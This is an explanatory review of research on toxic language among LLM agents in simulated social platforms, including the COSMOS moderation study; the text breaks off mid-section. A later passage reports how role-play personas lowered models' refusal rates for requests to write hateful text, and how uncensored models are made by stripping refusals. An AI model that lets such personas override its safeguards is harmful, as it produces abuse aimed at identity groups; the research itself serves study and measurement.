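# Toxic behaviour among language-model agents in simulated social networks, and the effect of contentious topics

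## Simulated social platforms, language-model agents and toxicity

A simulated social platform is a computer program that imitates a site such as Reddit or X without human users. Its accounts belong to large language model (LLM) agents. Each agent is a program that plays one user, using the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT to choose actions such as posting or replying and to write the text. Researchers run from a few dozen to many thousands of these agents and study what they write. Some populations are more polite than real social media users, while others produce insults, slurs and hostile threads. Researchers want to know what causes the hostility and whether subjects such as immigration or abortion provoke more of it than food or travel.

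Social simulation is much older than language models. *Y Social* (Rossetti, Stella and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the 1960s and cites Thomas Schelling's model of segregation as a classic case. In such models, an agent consists of a few numbers and a rule. Its opinion, for example, might be a value that moves slightly towards its neighbours' values at every step. These agents write nothing, so researchers could not use them to study abusive language. Agents built on language models can write. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), a study of how personas affect simulated platforms, describes an early sandbox world of characters with memory and plans, followed by simulators such as OASIS, which imitates Twitter and Reddit and can hold millions of agents. The study itself builds on a Twitter-like framework.

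### How a simulated platform runs

Y Social, the platform that Rossetti and colleagues built, is a good example because several later studies use it or a similar platform. It has three parts. One server stores the posts, comments, likes and follows, keeps the simulation's clock, and ranks the content each agent sees. A second server runs the language model. A client connects the two servers by defining the agents, assembling each prompt (the text that goes into the model), and passing the model's answer back for storage. All the model's information about the platform at a given moment is in the prompt.

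Every prompt opens with a persona, a description of the character the model should play. In Y Social this covers age, political leaning, interests, education and five personality traits, each set high or low, for 32 possible personalities. The prompt then lists fixed rules: the model must not refuse to answer, must keep its texts to 200 characters, and must not "generate unacceptable content but act coherently with your character profile", two demands that conflict for some characters.

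Take an invented agent, a 52-year-old Republican with low agreeableness who is interested in healthcare and immigration. One simulated hour goes like this:

1. The client activates a share of the agents. The share varies with the hour of the day, following the activity of real users on the network Bluesky.
2. The client sends the model a list of actions (post, comment, reply, read, search, share news, do nothing and so on) and the model returns one. Suppose it returns "comment".
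3. The recommender system, the algorithm that fills the feed, draws up a shortlist of recent posts, and the client picks one at random.
4. The client builds a prompt from the persona, the chosen post and a few earlier posts in the same thread (up to five in the example configuration), with an instruction to add to the conversation.
5. The model writes a comment. The server stores it, and the recommender can now show it to other agents. In the run that Rossetti and colleagues describe, a text stayed in circulation for 36 simulated hours.

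The fifth step creates a feedback loop, because a vicious comment from our agent can become part of another agent's prompt an hour later and affect what that agent writes.

Small choices in this loop affect toxicity. One of Y Social's recommenders ranks recent posts by popularity, measured as likes plus dislikes, so a post that most agents dislike can rise as fast as one that most of them like. The order of the steps also matters. People usually reply to a post because of something in it, but a Y Social agent decides to comment before it sees any post, so a provocative post can affect the wording of its reply but not its decision to comment. Other designs put reading first. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), fifty agents check a queue of notifications and then reply, read, do something else or stop.

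Designs also differ in memory. Those fifty agents write notes to a memory that persists through the run. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) ran Y Social as a Reddit-like technology forum whose agents have no internal memory. The server keeps the threads and each agent's current interests, and the client puts the relevant pieces into each new prompt, with at most three earlier items from the thread. An insult an agent receives on Monday can hardly affect what it writes on Tuesday unless the feed or the thread shows it the insult again. This design can therefore capture a quarrel within a thread but is poorly suited to capturing a feud that continues beyond it.

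### What researchers mean by toxicity

The usual definition of toxicity comes from Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores comments automatically. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The service also gives separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity. Toxicity is broader than hate speech, which targets people for protected characteristics such as race or religion (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *Bye Bye Perspective API*). For example, "Shut up, you moron" is toxic but not hate speech.

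Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2025), in *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, adopt a different definition, which refers to interactions "designed to be inflammatory". This definition depends on intention, which is awkward to apply to a program, and in practice they measure toxicity with Perspective, as most other studies do. Perspective defines toxicity by a comment's effect on a human reader, so when a study reports that an agent's comment was toxic, it means that people would probably find the comment toxic. It doesn't mean that the comment would drive another agent away, and in Y Social the client's schedule largely determines which agents are active anyway.

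Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of comments by hand, so researchers use a classifier, a program that has learned from comments that people labelled. It gives each text a toxicity score from 0 to 1. Consider two invented comments about a cap on rents:

- "I don't agree. A cap will leave us with fewer flats to rent, not more."
- "Only a brain-dead idiot would defend this. Shut up and get out of our city."

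A classifier might give the first 0.04 and the second 0.93 (these scores are also invented). Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub discussion, presents the score as a probability. If "You are an idiot" scores 0.8, eight in ten readers would call it toxic. The score therefore doesn't measure severity, and a mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that half the readers miss. Hartmann and colleagues dispute even the eight-in-ten interpretation, because the scores don't correspond that neatly to any real-world quantity.

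Researchers count a text as toxic if its toxicity score is above a chosen threshold. *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* (Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues, 2024) uses a threshold of 0.6 for about 500 million human comments. A reply in a GitHub discussion suggests 0.7 as a starting point for Detoxify, an open classifier. A comment that scores 0.65 is toxic only under the first threshold, so two studies can report different toxicity rates (the share of texts above the threshold) for identical text.

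Many studies report the average toxicity score instead of the toxicity rate, which is the share of comments that count as toxic. The same average can correspond to different rates. If nine comments score 0.05 and a tenth scores 0.95, the average is 0.14 and the toxicity rate at a threshold of 0.6 is 10%. If all ten score 0.14, the average is the same but the rate is zero. The share of agents that were ever toxic is a third measure. On the human platforms that Avalle and colleagues studied, the toxicity rate was mostly below 10%, yet most active users had written at least one toxic comment.

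Perspective's last day will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Language models are one possible replacement. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) asks a model to answer yes or no to whether each comment meets Perspective's definition of toxicity.

### Disagreement and polarisation are different things

Disagreement can be civil, as it is in the first of the two comments about rent. Seckin, Truong and colleagues (2025) separate controversy from toxicity in *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts*. They call a post controversial if people are likely to argue about its subject, and they separately measure how toxic the post and its replies are. On Reddit, controversial posts tend to draw more toxic replies, but some highly controversial ones, including political posts, do not. So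 if agents argue more about gun control than about pasta, that alone is not evidence that they are more toxic about gun control.

Polarisation is distinct from toxicity, and the word has two senses. Opinions polarise when they move towards opposite ends of a scale. Affective polarisation is growing dislike and distrust of political outgroups, as *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) describes it. It is more closely related to toxicity, since people who despise the other side are more likely to say so rudely. This can happen without any change in opinions. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025), agents drifted towards neutral opinions and still wrote texts of varying toxicity. A study that tracks only opinions could therefore miss toxic conversations.

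### Instructed toxicity, emergent toxicity and the choice of model

A language model learns the statistical patterns of its training text. Barolo (2026) explains in *From Tokens to Agents* that most of this text comes from the web. About 85% of Dolma, a training collection published in full, comes from the web archive Common Crawl. The web contains a lot of abuse, so a model trained on it can generally produce abuse.

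Most developers then train the model further to refuse or avoid harmful and abusive text, which produces an aligned model. Tomašević and colleagues find aligned models poorly suited to simulating a rough forum, because they tend towards politeness and consensus. One remedy is an uncensored model, which someone has altered or retrained so that it seldom refuses. This is practical only if the developer has released the model's weights, the numbers set during training, for others to download and change. Tomašević and colleagues use Dolphin, an uncensored version of Mistral 24B, and Fidone and colleagues use an uncensored version of a smaller model, SOLAR-10B.

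The other remedy is to change the prompt. Rossetti and colleagues ran their demonstration on Meta's Llama 3 and told every agent to "avoid excessive politeness". In their instructions for comments, they also allowed agents to be emotional, "even controversial and provocative". Tomašević and colleagues go further and write a level of toxicity into each persona, giving 80% of agents "absolutely no", 15% "no" and 5% "moderately".

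Instructed toxicity is toxic text that the prompt or persona asks for or expressly permits. An agent marked "moderately" that writes an insult, for example, is doing roughly what its persona says. Emergent toxicity is toxic text that no instruction asked for and that depends on the interaction between agents, as when a thread between two ordinary personas turns nasty because each reply is a little sharper than the last. It is more interesting but harder to establish, because a researcher has to show both that the prompt did not invite the hostility and that the hostility goes away when the agents cannot read one another. Some toxic text is neither instructed nor emergent. If a persona described only as an angry populist posts a slur before it has read anything, the slur comes from what the model associates with that description.

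In practice, it can be unclear whether a prompt permits toxicity. A strict reader would say that "controversial and provocative" does not permit an insult, but a model may well interpret it as permission. Fidone and colleagues make the choice explicit by drafting three kinds of prompt: one that never mentions toxic language, one that permits it, and one that tells the model to fit its toxicity to the persona and the situation. Only the first could support a clear claim that toxicity emerged without instruction, and even then, an uncensored model has already had some of its resistance to toxic language removed.

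### Why people run these simulations

Many researchers use simulations as a stand-in for human platforms. Companies have restricted access to their data, and Fidone and colleagues add that toxic comments are sparse and that researchers observing a live site cannot hold everything else constant. In a simulation, they can run the same community with and without a moderation rule, without harming anyone. Other researchers want to learn how agents behave among themselves, which Rossetti and colleagues list first among their reasons for building Y Social. Tomašević and colleagues expect platforms to mix people with artificial users, and argue that researchers first need to know how artificial users behave without people.

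The value of a simulation result depends on whether researchers want to model human platforms or learn how the agents themselves behave. If a thousand aligned agents discussed abortion for a month without a single insult, the simulation would clearly be wrong as a model of Reddit, but the result would be informative, and perhaps reassuring, about those agents under those prompts. If a population of uncensored agents matched a real forum's toxicity rate, researchers who study human platforms would be encouraged, though a matching rate can still have the wrong causes. They would learn little about how the agents that companies deploy would treat one another, unless those agents run on a similar model with similar instructions.

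Instructing agents to be toxic also serves the two purposes differently. Researchers modelling human forums can adjust a persona marked "moderately" toxic until the output resembles a real forum, but for those studying agent behaviour, such a persona mostly tests whether the model follows it. Tomašević and colleagues have both aims, since they compare their forum with a real one and also present the work as a study of machines interacting with machines. Their comparison can be sound as a model of human forums, but the toxicity levels in the personas limit what the same runs reveal about agent behaviour.

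## The COSMOS simulation and its matched runs

An agent's prompt contains several possible causes of toxicity: the persona, the subject, the instructions and other agents' texts. To separate them, a researcher can run the same simulation twice and change only one thing. The second run is called a matched run, or counterfactual run. Fidone and colleagues built the simulator COSMOS (Counterfactual Simulations of Moderation Strategies) around this idea and published it in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference. They wanted to compare ways of moderating a forum, but their runs also bear on whether agents become toxic without instruction and whether toxicity spreads from one agent to another.

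### One turn in COSMOS

The 30 agents in COSMOS can only post and comment. They can't like, follow or repost. Fidone and colleagues took the agents' ages, incomes, political leanings and other demographic details from the General Social Survey, a survey of US residents. The personalities come from PANDORA, a collection of comments by about 10,000 Reddit users, which Gjurković, Karan and colleagues introduced in *PANDORA Talks* (2020). About 1,600 of those users have scores on the "Big Five" traits: agreeableness, openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism. Fidone and colleagues sampled 25 combinations of traits and added five outliers. Of the 30 agents, 20 are low or very low in agreeableness.

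A run lasts 50 time steps. At each step the program shuffles the agents and gives every one of them a turn, which goes like this:

1. The program chooses at random, with equal chances, whether the agent posts or comments. The language model plays no part in this choice.
2. For a post, the program draws a subject from a list of twenty, half of them neutral and half contentious. For a comment, it draws an existing text to reply to, favouring recent ones. An agent can't reply to itself or reply twice to the same text.
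3. The program fills a prompt with the persona and either the subject or the chosen text, together with the post that opened the thread. The model writes up to 100 words.
4. The program then fills a second prompt for the moderated run. The agent, the action and the subject or place in the thread are the same, but the prompt contains the moderated run's version of the thread and the latest moderation message the agent has received, if any. The model writes again with the same random seed, the number that fixes its random choices.
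5. Perspective API scores the second text. If the score is above 0.6, the program applies whichever moderation rule is under test.

Threads die out quickly because newer texts are more likely to attract replies. A text from time step *t* has a weight proportional to e^(t/3), so a text three steps older is about 2.7 times less likely to attract a reply, and one ten steps older is about 28 times less likely.

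A run with 30 agents and 50 steps produces about 1,500 texts. Fidone and colleagues ran five such simulations and paired each with eight moderated versions. They picked their uncensored model, SOLAR-10B, from three open candidates because it best predicted a sample of real Reddit comments.

In the unmoderated run, agents have no memory. The prompt for a post contains only a persona and a subject, and nothing that other agents have written, so reading a vicious thread at step 10 has no effect on the post an agent writes at step 11. Agents in COSMOS influence each other only through comments, which helps in judging the evidence for contagion.

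### The example thread

Fidone and colleagues illustrate the method with a thread about gay marriage. Agent 19, which plays a 30-year-old Republican man with very low agreeableness and very high neuroticism, writes a toxic post at time 1. The post is the same in both runs because they have not yet diverged, but in the moderated run Agent 19 then receives a message about it.

Agent 6, which plays a 76-year-old woman with high agreeableness, comments on the post. At time 3 Agent 19 replies in the thread, and its reply is milder in the moderated run than in the unmoderated one. At time 4 Agent 6 writes again, and its text is also milder in the moderated run, although no moderator has contacted it. Agent 6 has the same persona, subject and place in the thread in both runs, but it has read different text.

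This is contagion in reverse, though only in a single thread that the researchers chose as an illustration.

### What matching the runs achieves

Researchers who simulate epidemics use the same idea under the name of common random numbers. They give the baseline run and the intervention run the same random draws, so that luck affects both alike and largely cancels out. If Y₁ and Y₀ are the outcomes with and without the intervention in M pairs of runs, the variance of the estimated effect is

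(Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀)) / M,

as Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) set out in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*. For independent runs the covariance is zero. The more closely the paired runs track each other, the larger the covariance and the smaller the noise. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found that pairing exposed differences between policies in a simulated economy that the same number of independent runs left inconclusive.

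Two runs can share a random seed and still be poorly matched. Buffalo and colleagues give the example of a placebo vaccine. For each vaccinated person, the program makes one extra random draw to check whether the vaccine worked. The vaccine never works, but each extra draw shifts every later draw by one place, so different people fall ill in the two runs. COSMOS avoids this problem at the platform level by drawing each action, subject and reply target once and using it in both runs.

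The runs are less closely matched in the wording of their texts. The common seed guarantees equal outputs only when the prompts are equal. Changing one sentence in the thread also changes the model's probabilities for the next word, so the reply can differ for reasons unrelated to how polite that sentence was. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a stricter procedure, which reuses the same random noise for each token (a word or piece of a word) and favours the original token unless the new prompt has made another one relatively more likely. Fidone and colleagues describe no such step. A difference between two versions of one comment is therefore weak evidence, and an average over several hundred such pairs would be much stronger evidence.

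Even so, COSMOS matches its runs more tightly than some later work. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026), which simulates traders, gave paired runs the same starting conditions but set no seed for the language model in its first experiments. The paired runs could differ before the event under study, so the paper treats its estimates as containing leftover sampling noise.

With enough matched runs, researchers can ask more than whether the average changed. Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Causal*, work through an invented case in which 30% of threads escalate to harassment without an automated peacemaker and 8% escalate with it. From these two rates they calculate:

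- The probability of necessity is 1 − 0.08/0.30 = 0.73. If a thread escalated without the peacemaker, there is a 73% chance that it would have stayed civil with it.
- The probability of sufficiency is 1 − 0.70/0.92 = 0.24. Of the threads that stayed civil with the peacemaker, only 24% would have escalated without it.

So the lack of a peacemaker can explain most of the fights in threads without one, even if most of the peaceful threads with a peacemaker would have stayed peaceful anyway. The formulas are exact only if the researcher assigns the intervention independently of what is happening in the thread and the intervention never makes a thread worse. The first condition is easy to meet in a simulation, but the second is harder to guarantee. If the intervention sometimes makes a thread worse, the formulas give lower bounds. Goyal and colleagues add that the results are true of the simulator,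 and that their relevance to a real forum depends on how well the simulator reproduces the real rates.

The same calculation would work for contagion if the matched runs differed by a toxic comment instead of by the presence of a peacemaker. A researcher would take a few hundred threads, replace one toxic comment in each with a civil one on the same subject, and rerun the rest of the thread. COSMOS could do this with little change, but Fidone and colleagues used it to vary moderation.

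### Three prompts and the question of emergence

Before the main runs, Fidone and colleagues tested their three kinds of prompt and compared the resulting toxicity scores with those of the Reddit comments in PANDORA.

| Instruction about toxic language | Toxicity rate | Distance from Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of it | 0.03% | 1.37 |
| Permission to use it | 27.43% | 0.57 |
| Decide whether to use it, given personality and context | 8.12% | 0.07 |

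The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)), which is zero when the distributions p and q are identical. Fidone and colleagues chose the third prompt because its distribution was closest to Reddit's.

The model was uncensored and two thirds of the personas were disagreeable, yet only 0.03% of what it wrote was toxic until the instructions mentioned toxicity. Fidone and colleagues conclude that the model leans towards safe language even with its refusals removed, and that it needs further instructions to "unlock" toxicity. When the instructions simply permitted toxicity, the model produced too much of it.

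The comparison has two flaws. Judging by the prompts Fidone and colleagues print, agents with the no-mention prompt chose their own subject for a post, while agents with permission received one (the accompanying text describes the reverse). Some of the gap in toxicity between posts could therefore come from agents choosing harmless subjects. The choice of subject can't explain the whole gap, because the instructions for comments differ only in the sentence of permission, and with an overall rate of 0.03% hardly any comments can have been toxic either. The size of the test is also unclear, because Fidone and colleagues mention 50 outputs per prompt and variant, but a rate as low as 0.03% requires around 3,000 texts.

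The overall level of toxicity in COSMOS results from an instruction in the prompt, although Fidone and colleagues describe the toxicity as emergent. The prompt lists swears, insults, obscenities and identity attacks and tells the agent to decide whether to use them. Without any such line, toxicity nearly vanishes. Fidone and colleagues argue that a prompt should neither promote nor inhibit toxic language, and they chose this one because it produced a level of toxicity close to that of real users, which they treat as the sign of a neutral prompt. This is a sensible standard for a model of Reddit, but meeting it doesn't make the toxicity emergent.

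The prompt does less to determine which agents are toxic and where, and in these respects the results look similar to those for real users. In both the simulation and PANDORA, toxicity falls with agreeableness and conscientiousness and rises slightly with neuroticism. The rank correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1, are −0.32 for agreeableness (−0.18 among real users), −0.16 for conscientiousness (−0.11) and 0.07 for neuroticism (0.04). An agent's toxicity scores also vary from text to text about as much as a Reddit user's, with an average standard deviation of 0.20 against 0.17.

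But the prompt tells agents to base the decision on their personality, and a model can easily infer that a person with "very low" agreeableness swears more. The simulated correlations are all stronger than the real ones, as one would expect if the model were acting out the labels. The statistical significance (p < 0.01) is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the thousands of texts in the calculation come from only 30 personas, and a few unusual ones could shift the result.

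### Does toxicity spread between agents?

Fidone and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence for contagion besides the example thread. One is that a text's toxicity correlates with the toxicity of its replies, at 0.39 across the unmoderated runs. They take this as proof that agents influence one another.

The COSMOS program matches agents with text to reply to based only on how recent the text is, so a hostile agent is no more likely than a pleasant one to land in a hostile thread. The correlation therefore can't be explained by hostile agents seeking out hostile threads, as a similar correlation on a human platform could be.

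Some of the 0.39 correlation could well still come from the subjects of the threads, since half the subjects in COSMOS are contentious by design. If agents ignored how a text was worded and reacted only to its subject, their texts might score 0.5 on average for abortion and 0.1 for food. Replies would then tend to match the toxicity of the texts they answered, and the correlation would be positive even though no agent had affected another's tone. Calculating the correlation separately within each subject would remove most of this problem, but Fidone and colleagues report only the pooled figure.

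The prompt also complicates the interpretation of contagion, because it tells a commenting agent to consider "the context of the thread" when deciding whether to use toxic language. An agent that answers insults with insults is, to some degree, following that instruction. Even a perfectly measured contagion effect in COSMOS might therefore not occur under a prompt that didn't encourage agents to match the tone of what they read. The simulator can't easily test this with this model, because there would be almost no toxicity to spread if the prompt didn't mention it.

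The other evidence comes from a run with only six agents, the five with the highest median toxicity in the main runs and the one with the lowest. Fidone and colleagues extended it to 250 steps, which gives the same total of about 1,500 texts. All six agents, including the mildest, became more toxic than in the full population.

This is better evidence than the correlation, because the surrounding agents changed while the list of subjects stayed the same. The rise among the five toxic agents is particularly persuasive, because if they had reached the top of the ranking partly by luck, they should have scored lower the second time. The result for the mildest agent is weaker evidence. An agent chosen for having the lowest score is likely to score a little higher by chance on any second measurement, and this is only one agent in one run.

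The agents' posts could have helped check whether toxicity spread among the six. A post's prompt contains nothing written by other agents, so changing which agents are present can't affect the post. If toxicity spread, the agents' comments should have become more toxic while their posts stayed the same. If the posts also became more toxic, something else contributed, such as an unlucky draw of subjects. Fidone and colleagues give only one median per agent, which combines posts and comments.

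The matched runs could settle more directly whether toxicity is contagious. The relevant comments are replies to texts that moderation has changed, written by agents that have never received a moderation message themselves. Each has a counterpart in the unmoderated run with the same author, subject and position, so neither the subject nor the persona can explain a difference between the two. If the replies were milder on average than their counterparts wherever the text above them was also milder, the difference would be due to contagion.

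Fidone and colleagues don't report this comparison. Their totals for each kind of moderation combine the effect on agents that received messages with the effect on agents that only read them. The matched runs therefore add less to the case for contagion than they could have. They provide one thread in which the expected effect occurred and a design that could be used to count how often it occurs. The six-agent run makes some contagion likely, at least under this prompt, but the size of the effect is unknown and 0.39 is not an estimate of it.

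### Messages and bans

Fidone and colleagues tested two kinds of moderation. In the first, an agent that writes a toxic text receives a message, which then appears in its later prompts. The message is either a standard warning or a personal one that the language model writes based on the agent's profile and the toxic text. For the personal messages, the model is either left to choose the tone, instructed to write with empathy, or instructed to write with authority. In the second kind, the program bans an agent once its toxic texts exceed a tolerance of 1, 2, 4 or 8, so an agent with a tolerance of 1 is banned after its second toxic text.

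The outcome is the change in total toxicity, which is the sum of the scores of all texts. The averages below are plain means of the five runs.

| Moderation | Range over five runs | Average | Texts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard message | −6% to +5% | −2% | none |
| Personal message, free tone | −11% to 0% | −8% | none |
| Personal message, empathetic | −10% to +6% | −3% | none |
| Personal message, authoritative | −5% to +6% | −2% | none |
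| Ban, tolerance 1 | −58% to −45% | −53% | 45% |
| Ban, tolerance 2 | −47% to −29% | −40% | 32% |
| Ban, tolerance 4 | −28% to −17% | −23% | 16% |
| Ban, tolerance 8 | −8% to −4% | −6% | 4% |

The messages had little effect on toxicity. Of their 20 results, only two are significant at the 5% level, both in the first run, and no message reduced toxicity in the second run. Fidone and colleagues conclude that personalised moderation is more effective, and the personal message with a free tone has the best average. However, they tested each strategy against the unmoderated run and not against the other strategies, so the advantage of personal over standard messages rests on comparing small numbers without a statistical test.

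Two technical choices may have hidden a larger effect. In the prompt test, about 28% of the texts written with the chosen prompt lacked the correct tags around the post or comment. When this happened only in the moderated run, the program substituted the unmoderated text, which pulls the measured effect towards zero. The Mann–Whitney test used for significance also treats the two runs as independent samples, even though each text in one run is matched to a text in the other, so it loses much of the precision that matching provides.

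Another choice works in the opposite direction. Once an agent has received a message, its prompt includes an instruction to consider "past moderation" when deciding whether to use toxic language. An average reduction of 2% to 8% is modest given this reminder, which real users don't get.

*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) describes a field experiment on real users by Bär and colleagues, in which replies that a language model had tailored to the context could increase toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posting. This is roughly the reverse of the ranking in COSMOS. The two settings differ in many ways, and COSMOS's moderator had the advantage of reading each user's personality scores, but the simulation isn't evidence that personal messages work better on people.

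The bans appear to reduce toxicity far more, but mostly because they remove so many texts. Under the strictest ban, total toxicity fell by 54% in the first run. That ban removed 45% of all texts, averaged over the five runs, and deleting the same share at random would also have cut total toxicity by about 45%. The average score of the remaining texts fell by only about 15%. Fidone and colleagues similarly find that the ban is only slightly better than chance at selecting toxic texts. The average of the share of toxic texts it removed and the share of non-toxic texts it kept is 0.55, compared with 0.50 for random removal. By their count, the 45% removed includes 27% that was not toxic.

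The algorithm also means that a ban can't improve anyone's behaviour in COSMOS. Banned agents receive no messages, so no agent's prompt records the moderation. Every surviving comment replies to a surviving text, so the model has the same prompt and seed in both runs and writes the same words. The moderated run is therefore the unmoderated one without the banned agents' later texts and the replies beneath them. An agent due to answer a missing text stays silent, whereas a real user would scroll on and answer something else.

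*If It Looks Like a User* (Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of subtraction by simulating the spread of low-quality information about vaccines among agents that follow numerical rules instead of using a language model. It compared deleting the worst accounts after the fact with banning them during the run. For the methods that were good at finding harmful accounts, deletion after the fact overestimated the benefit, because the remaining users reshared more low-quality content once the banned accounts were gone. Resharing is not the same as insulting people, but a similar overestimate is probably present here, so the 54% is best read as an upper limit.

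The ban figures can also be used to estimate toxicity in the unmoderated runs. If the ban removed 45% of all texts, and 27% of all texts were harmless but removed anyway, then at least 18% of the texts in an unmoderated run were toxic. Combined with the score of 0.55, these figures imply a toxicity rate of about 35%. The same prompt had produced a rate of 8.12% in the preliminary test, where it closely matched Reddit. Contagion may be one reason for the gap, since agents in a full run reply to threads that are already toxic. The preliminary test also included prompts with a moderation message, which may have lowered its rate. The close match to Reddit applies to separate texts from the preliminary test, and the community simulated with that prompt seems to have been considerably more toxic than Reddit.

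Where moderation had an effect, it mostly reduced toxicity in the most toxic fifth of texts. It had the largest effect on agents low in agreeableness and conscientiousness and high in neuroticism, which is unsurprising because they wrote most of the toxic texts.

Fidone and colleagues list several limits. About 7% of the texts were repetitive failures that did not resemble social media posts. No human judges assessed whether the conversations, or the agents' reactions to moderation, were realistic. The simulations are expensive, so the population is small. The model may carry social biases from its training data, and it may respond unusually well to the moderators' messages because it wrote them as well as the users' texts. The researchers plan to add follows and likes so that like-minded agents can find each other. That would make COSMOS more like a real platform, but hostile agents could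 then gather in hostile threads, which would make a correlation between texts and replies even harder to interpret.

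## What the model, the persona and the prompt contribute

In COSMOS, neither an uncensored model nor disagreeable personas produced much toxicity until the instructions mentioned it.

A model writes by continuing text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, the program picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Everything in the prompt affects these probabilities. An insult is more likely to follow the words "You people are" in a thread full of insults than in one about planning permission.

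Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, describe this as playing characters. Pre-training on a huge collection of text enables a model to predict what many kinds of people would write. Post-training, the stage that includes safety training, then teaches it to play one particular character, a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. A simplified way to write this is

P(toxic reply | prompt) = Σ P(character | prompt) × P(toxic reply | character, prompt),

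where the sum runs over all the characters the model might play. Suppose that a plain prompt gives hostile characters a weight of 2%, that they insult someone in half their replies, and that no other character ever does (all these numbers are invented). The toxicity rate is then 1%. If an angry persona or a few abusive example posts raise the weight to 40%, the rate becomes 20%, although the model itself is the same.

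Lu and colleagues studied how three open models represent the assistant persona. They had each model answer the same 240 questions as 275 different characters and recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The characters' activations differed most in how closely they resembled the assistant's. In two of the three models, the fool, the zealot and the narcissist were among the least similar. When the researchers shifted the activations away from the assistant's, the models took on other characters more readily, and shifting them towards the assistant's reinforced harmless behaviour. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" a model to the assistant. They didn't study forums, but the angry partisans of a simulated forum are probably also very unlike the assistant.

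### What safety training changes

*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) compared two small models with versions that their developers had further trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model the beginnings of passages to continue, only some of which were likely to draw toxic continuations.

| Model | Ordinary prompts | Toxic prompts |
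|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base version | 20.3% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 2.6% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B, base version | 21.7% | 99.5% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 4.7% | 79.3% |

Zhang and colleagues describe these percentages as average toxicity scores, which can't be right, because the 98.8% for Llama is higher than its reported expected maximum score of 0.84. The figures are more likely to be the share of prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation in several attempts, which is the usual measure of this name. They therefore can't be compared with the toxicity rates of other studies, but the versions can still be compared with each other. Tuning cut the figure by three quarters to seven eighths for ordinary prompts, but by only about a fifth to a third for toxic ones.

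Refusals and politeness are separate results of safety training. People typically make an uncensored model by removing the refusals from an instruction-tuned one, which leaves much of the learned politeness in place. This would explain why the uncensored model that Fidone and colleagues used was mild by default. A base model, which has had no such tuning, might behave quite differently in the same forum.

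### Personas, and requests for abuse

Researchers knew before 2025 that a persona can weaken a model's safety training. *@GrokSet* (2026), a study of conversations on X between users and the chatbot Grok, cites 2023 work by Deshpande and colleagues for the observation that users get around a model's filters by telling it to play a character.

*PersonaHate* (2026) measured how personas affect refusals. It requested hateful text about 34 identity groups from three aligned models, both directly and through 100 personas, with 3,400 prompts per model in each condition. The personas lowered the refusal rate from 96.2% to 29.5% for GPT-4o-mini, from 100% to 79.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 100% to 87.7% for Claude 3 Haiku. Refusals were identified by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so a reply that avoided the request without using such a phrase would have counted as compliance. Because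 every prompt requested hateful text, the results show that a persona makes a model more likely to comply with such a request, but not that a persona produces abuse without one.

A model that complies may still write something mild. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer et al., 2026) used GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Llama 3.3 70B to write group chats among eleven teenagers: a victim, two bullies and four supporters on each side. In one scenario, a shy boy invites his classmates to his ballet performance. The prompt allowed profanity and aggression, and the researchers sent it again whenever a model refused. They compared the generated chats with ten in which real teenagers role-played the same scenarios.

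The teenagers' chats had an average toxicity score of 0.27 for bullies, 0.06 for victims and about 0.19 across all four roles. GPT-4o scored lower than the teenagers in every role, by 0.16 on average, which puts it at roughly 0.03. Grok-2's scores were off by 0.18, mostly because they were too high, and Llama's were off by only 0.06. Three judges read excerpts without knowing their origin. They found bullying in every excerpt from Grok-2 and Llama but in only two thirds of those from GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o had the same instructions and had stopped refusing.

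The study shows how much the choice of model matters when the prompt is the same. It can't show how separate agents would react to each other, because one model wrote all sides of each chat. The human baseline is also small, at ten chats, and the teenagers were acting too.

Grok's public replies on X give some idea of how a deployed model behaves without a researcher's prompt. In *@GrokSet*, the classifier Detoxify was run over the whole collection and flagged 366 replies in at least one category, 117 of them as toxic and none as severely toxic. When the researchers read the flagged replies, they found that Grok was rarely toxic unprompted. In many cases, a user had told Grok to play a character. In others, a user had written in aggressive slang or profanity and Grok had answered in the same style. The second pattern resembles contagion, except that the model picked up its tone from a human.

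### Agents built from a user's own tweets

The personas so far are descriptions, but a researcher can also show the model what a person has written, as Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) did in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*. They took 1,186 users from a collection of 21 million interactions on X about the 2024 US presidential election. Each agent played one user and replied to the tweets that user had answered, so each of about 3,900 human replies has a counterpart from every model.

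They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families: Google's Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two Mistral models with 7 and 123 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V2 and V3. Each model ran with two prompts:

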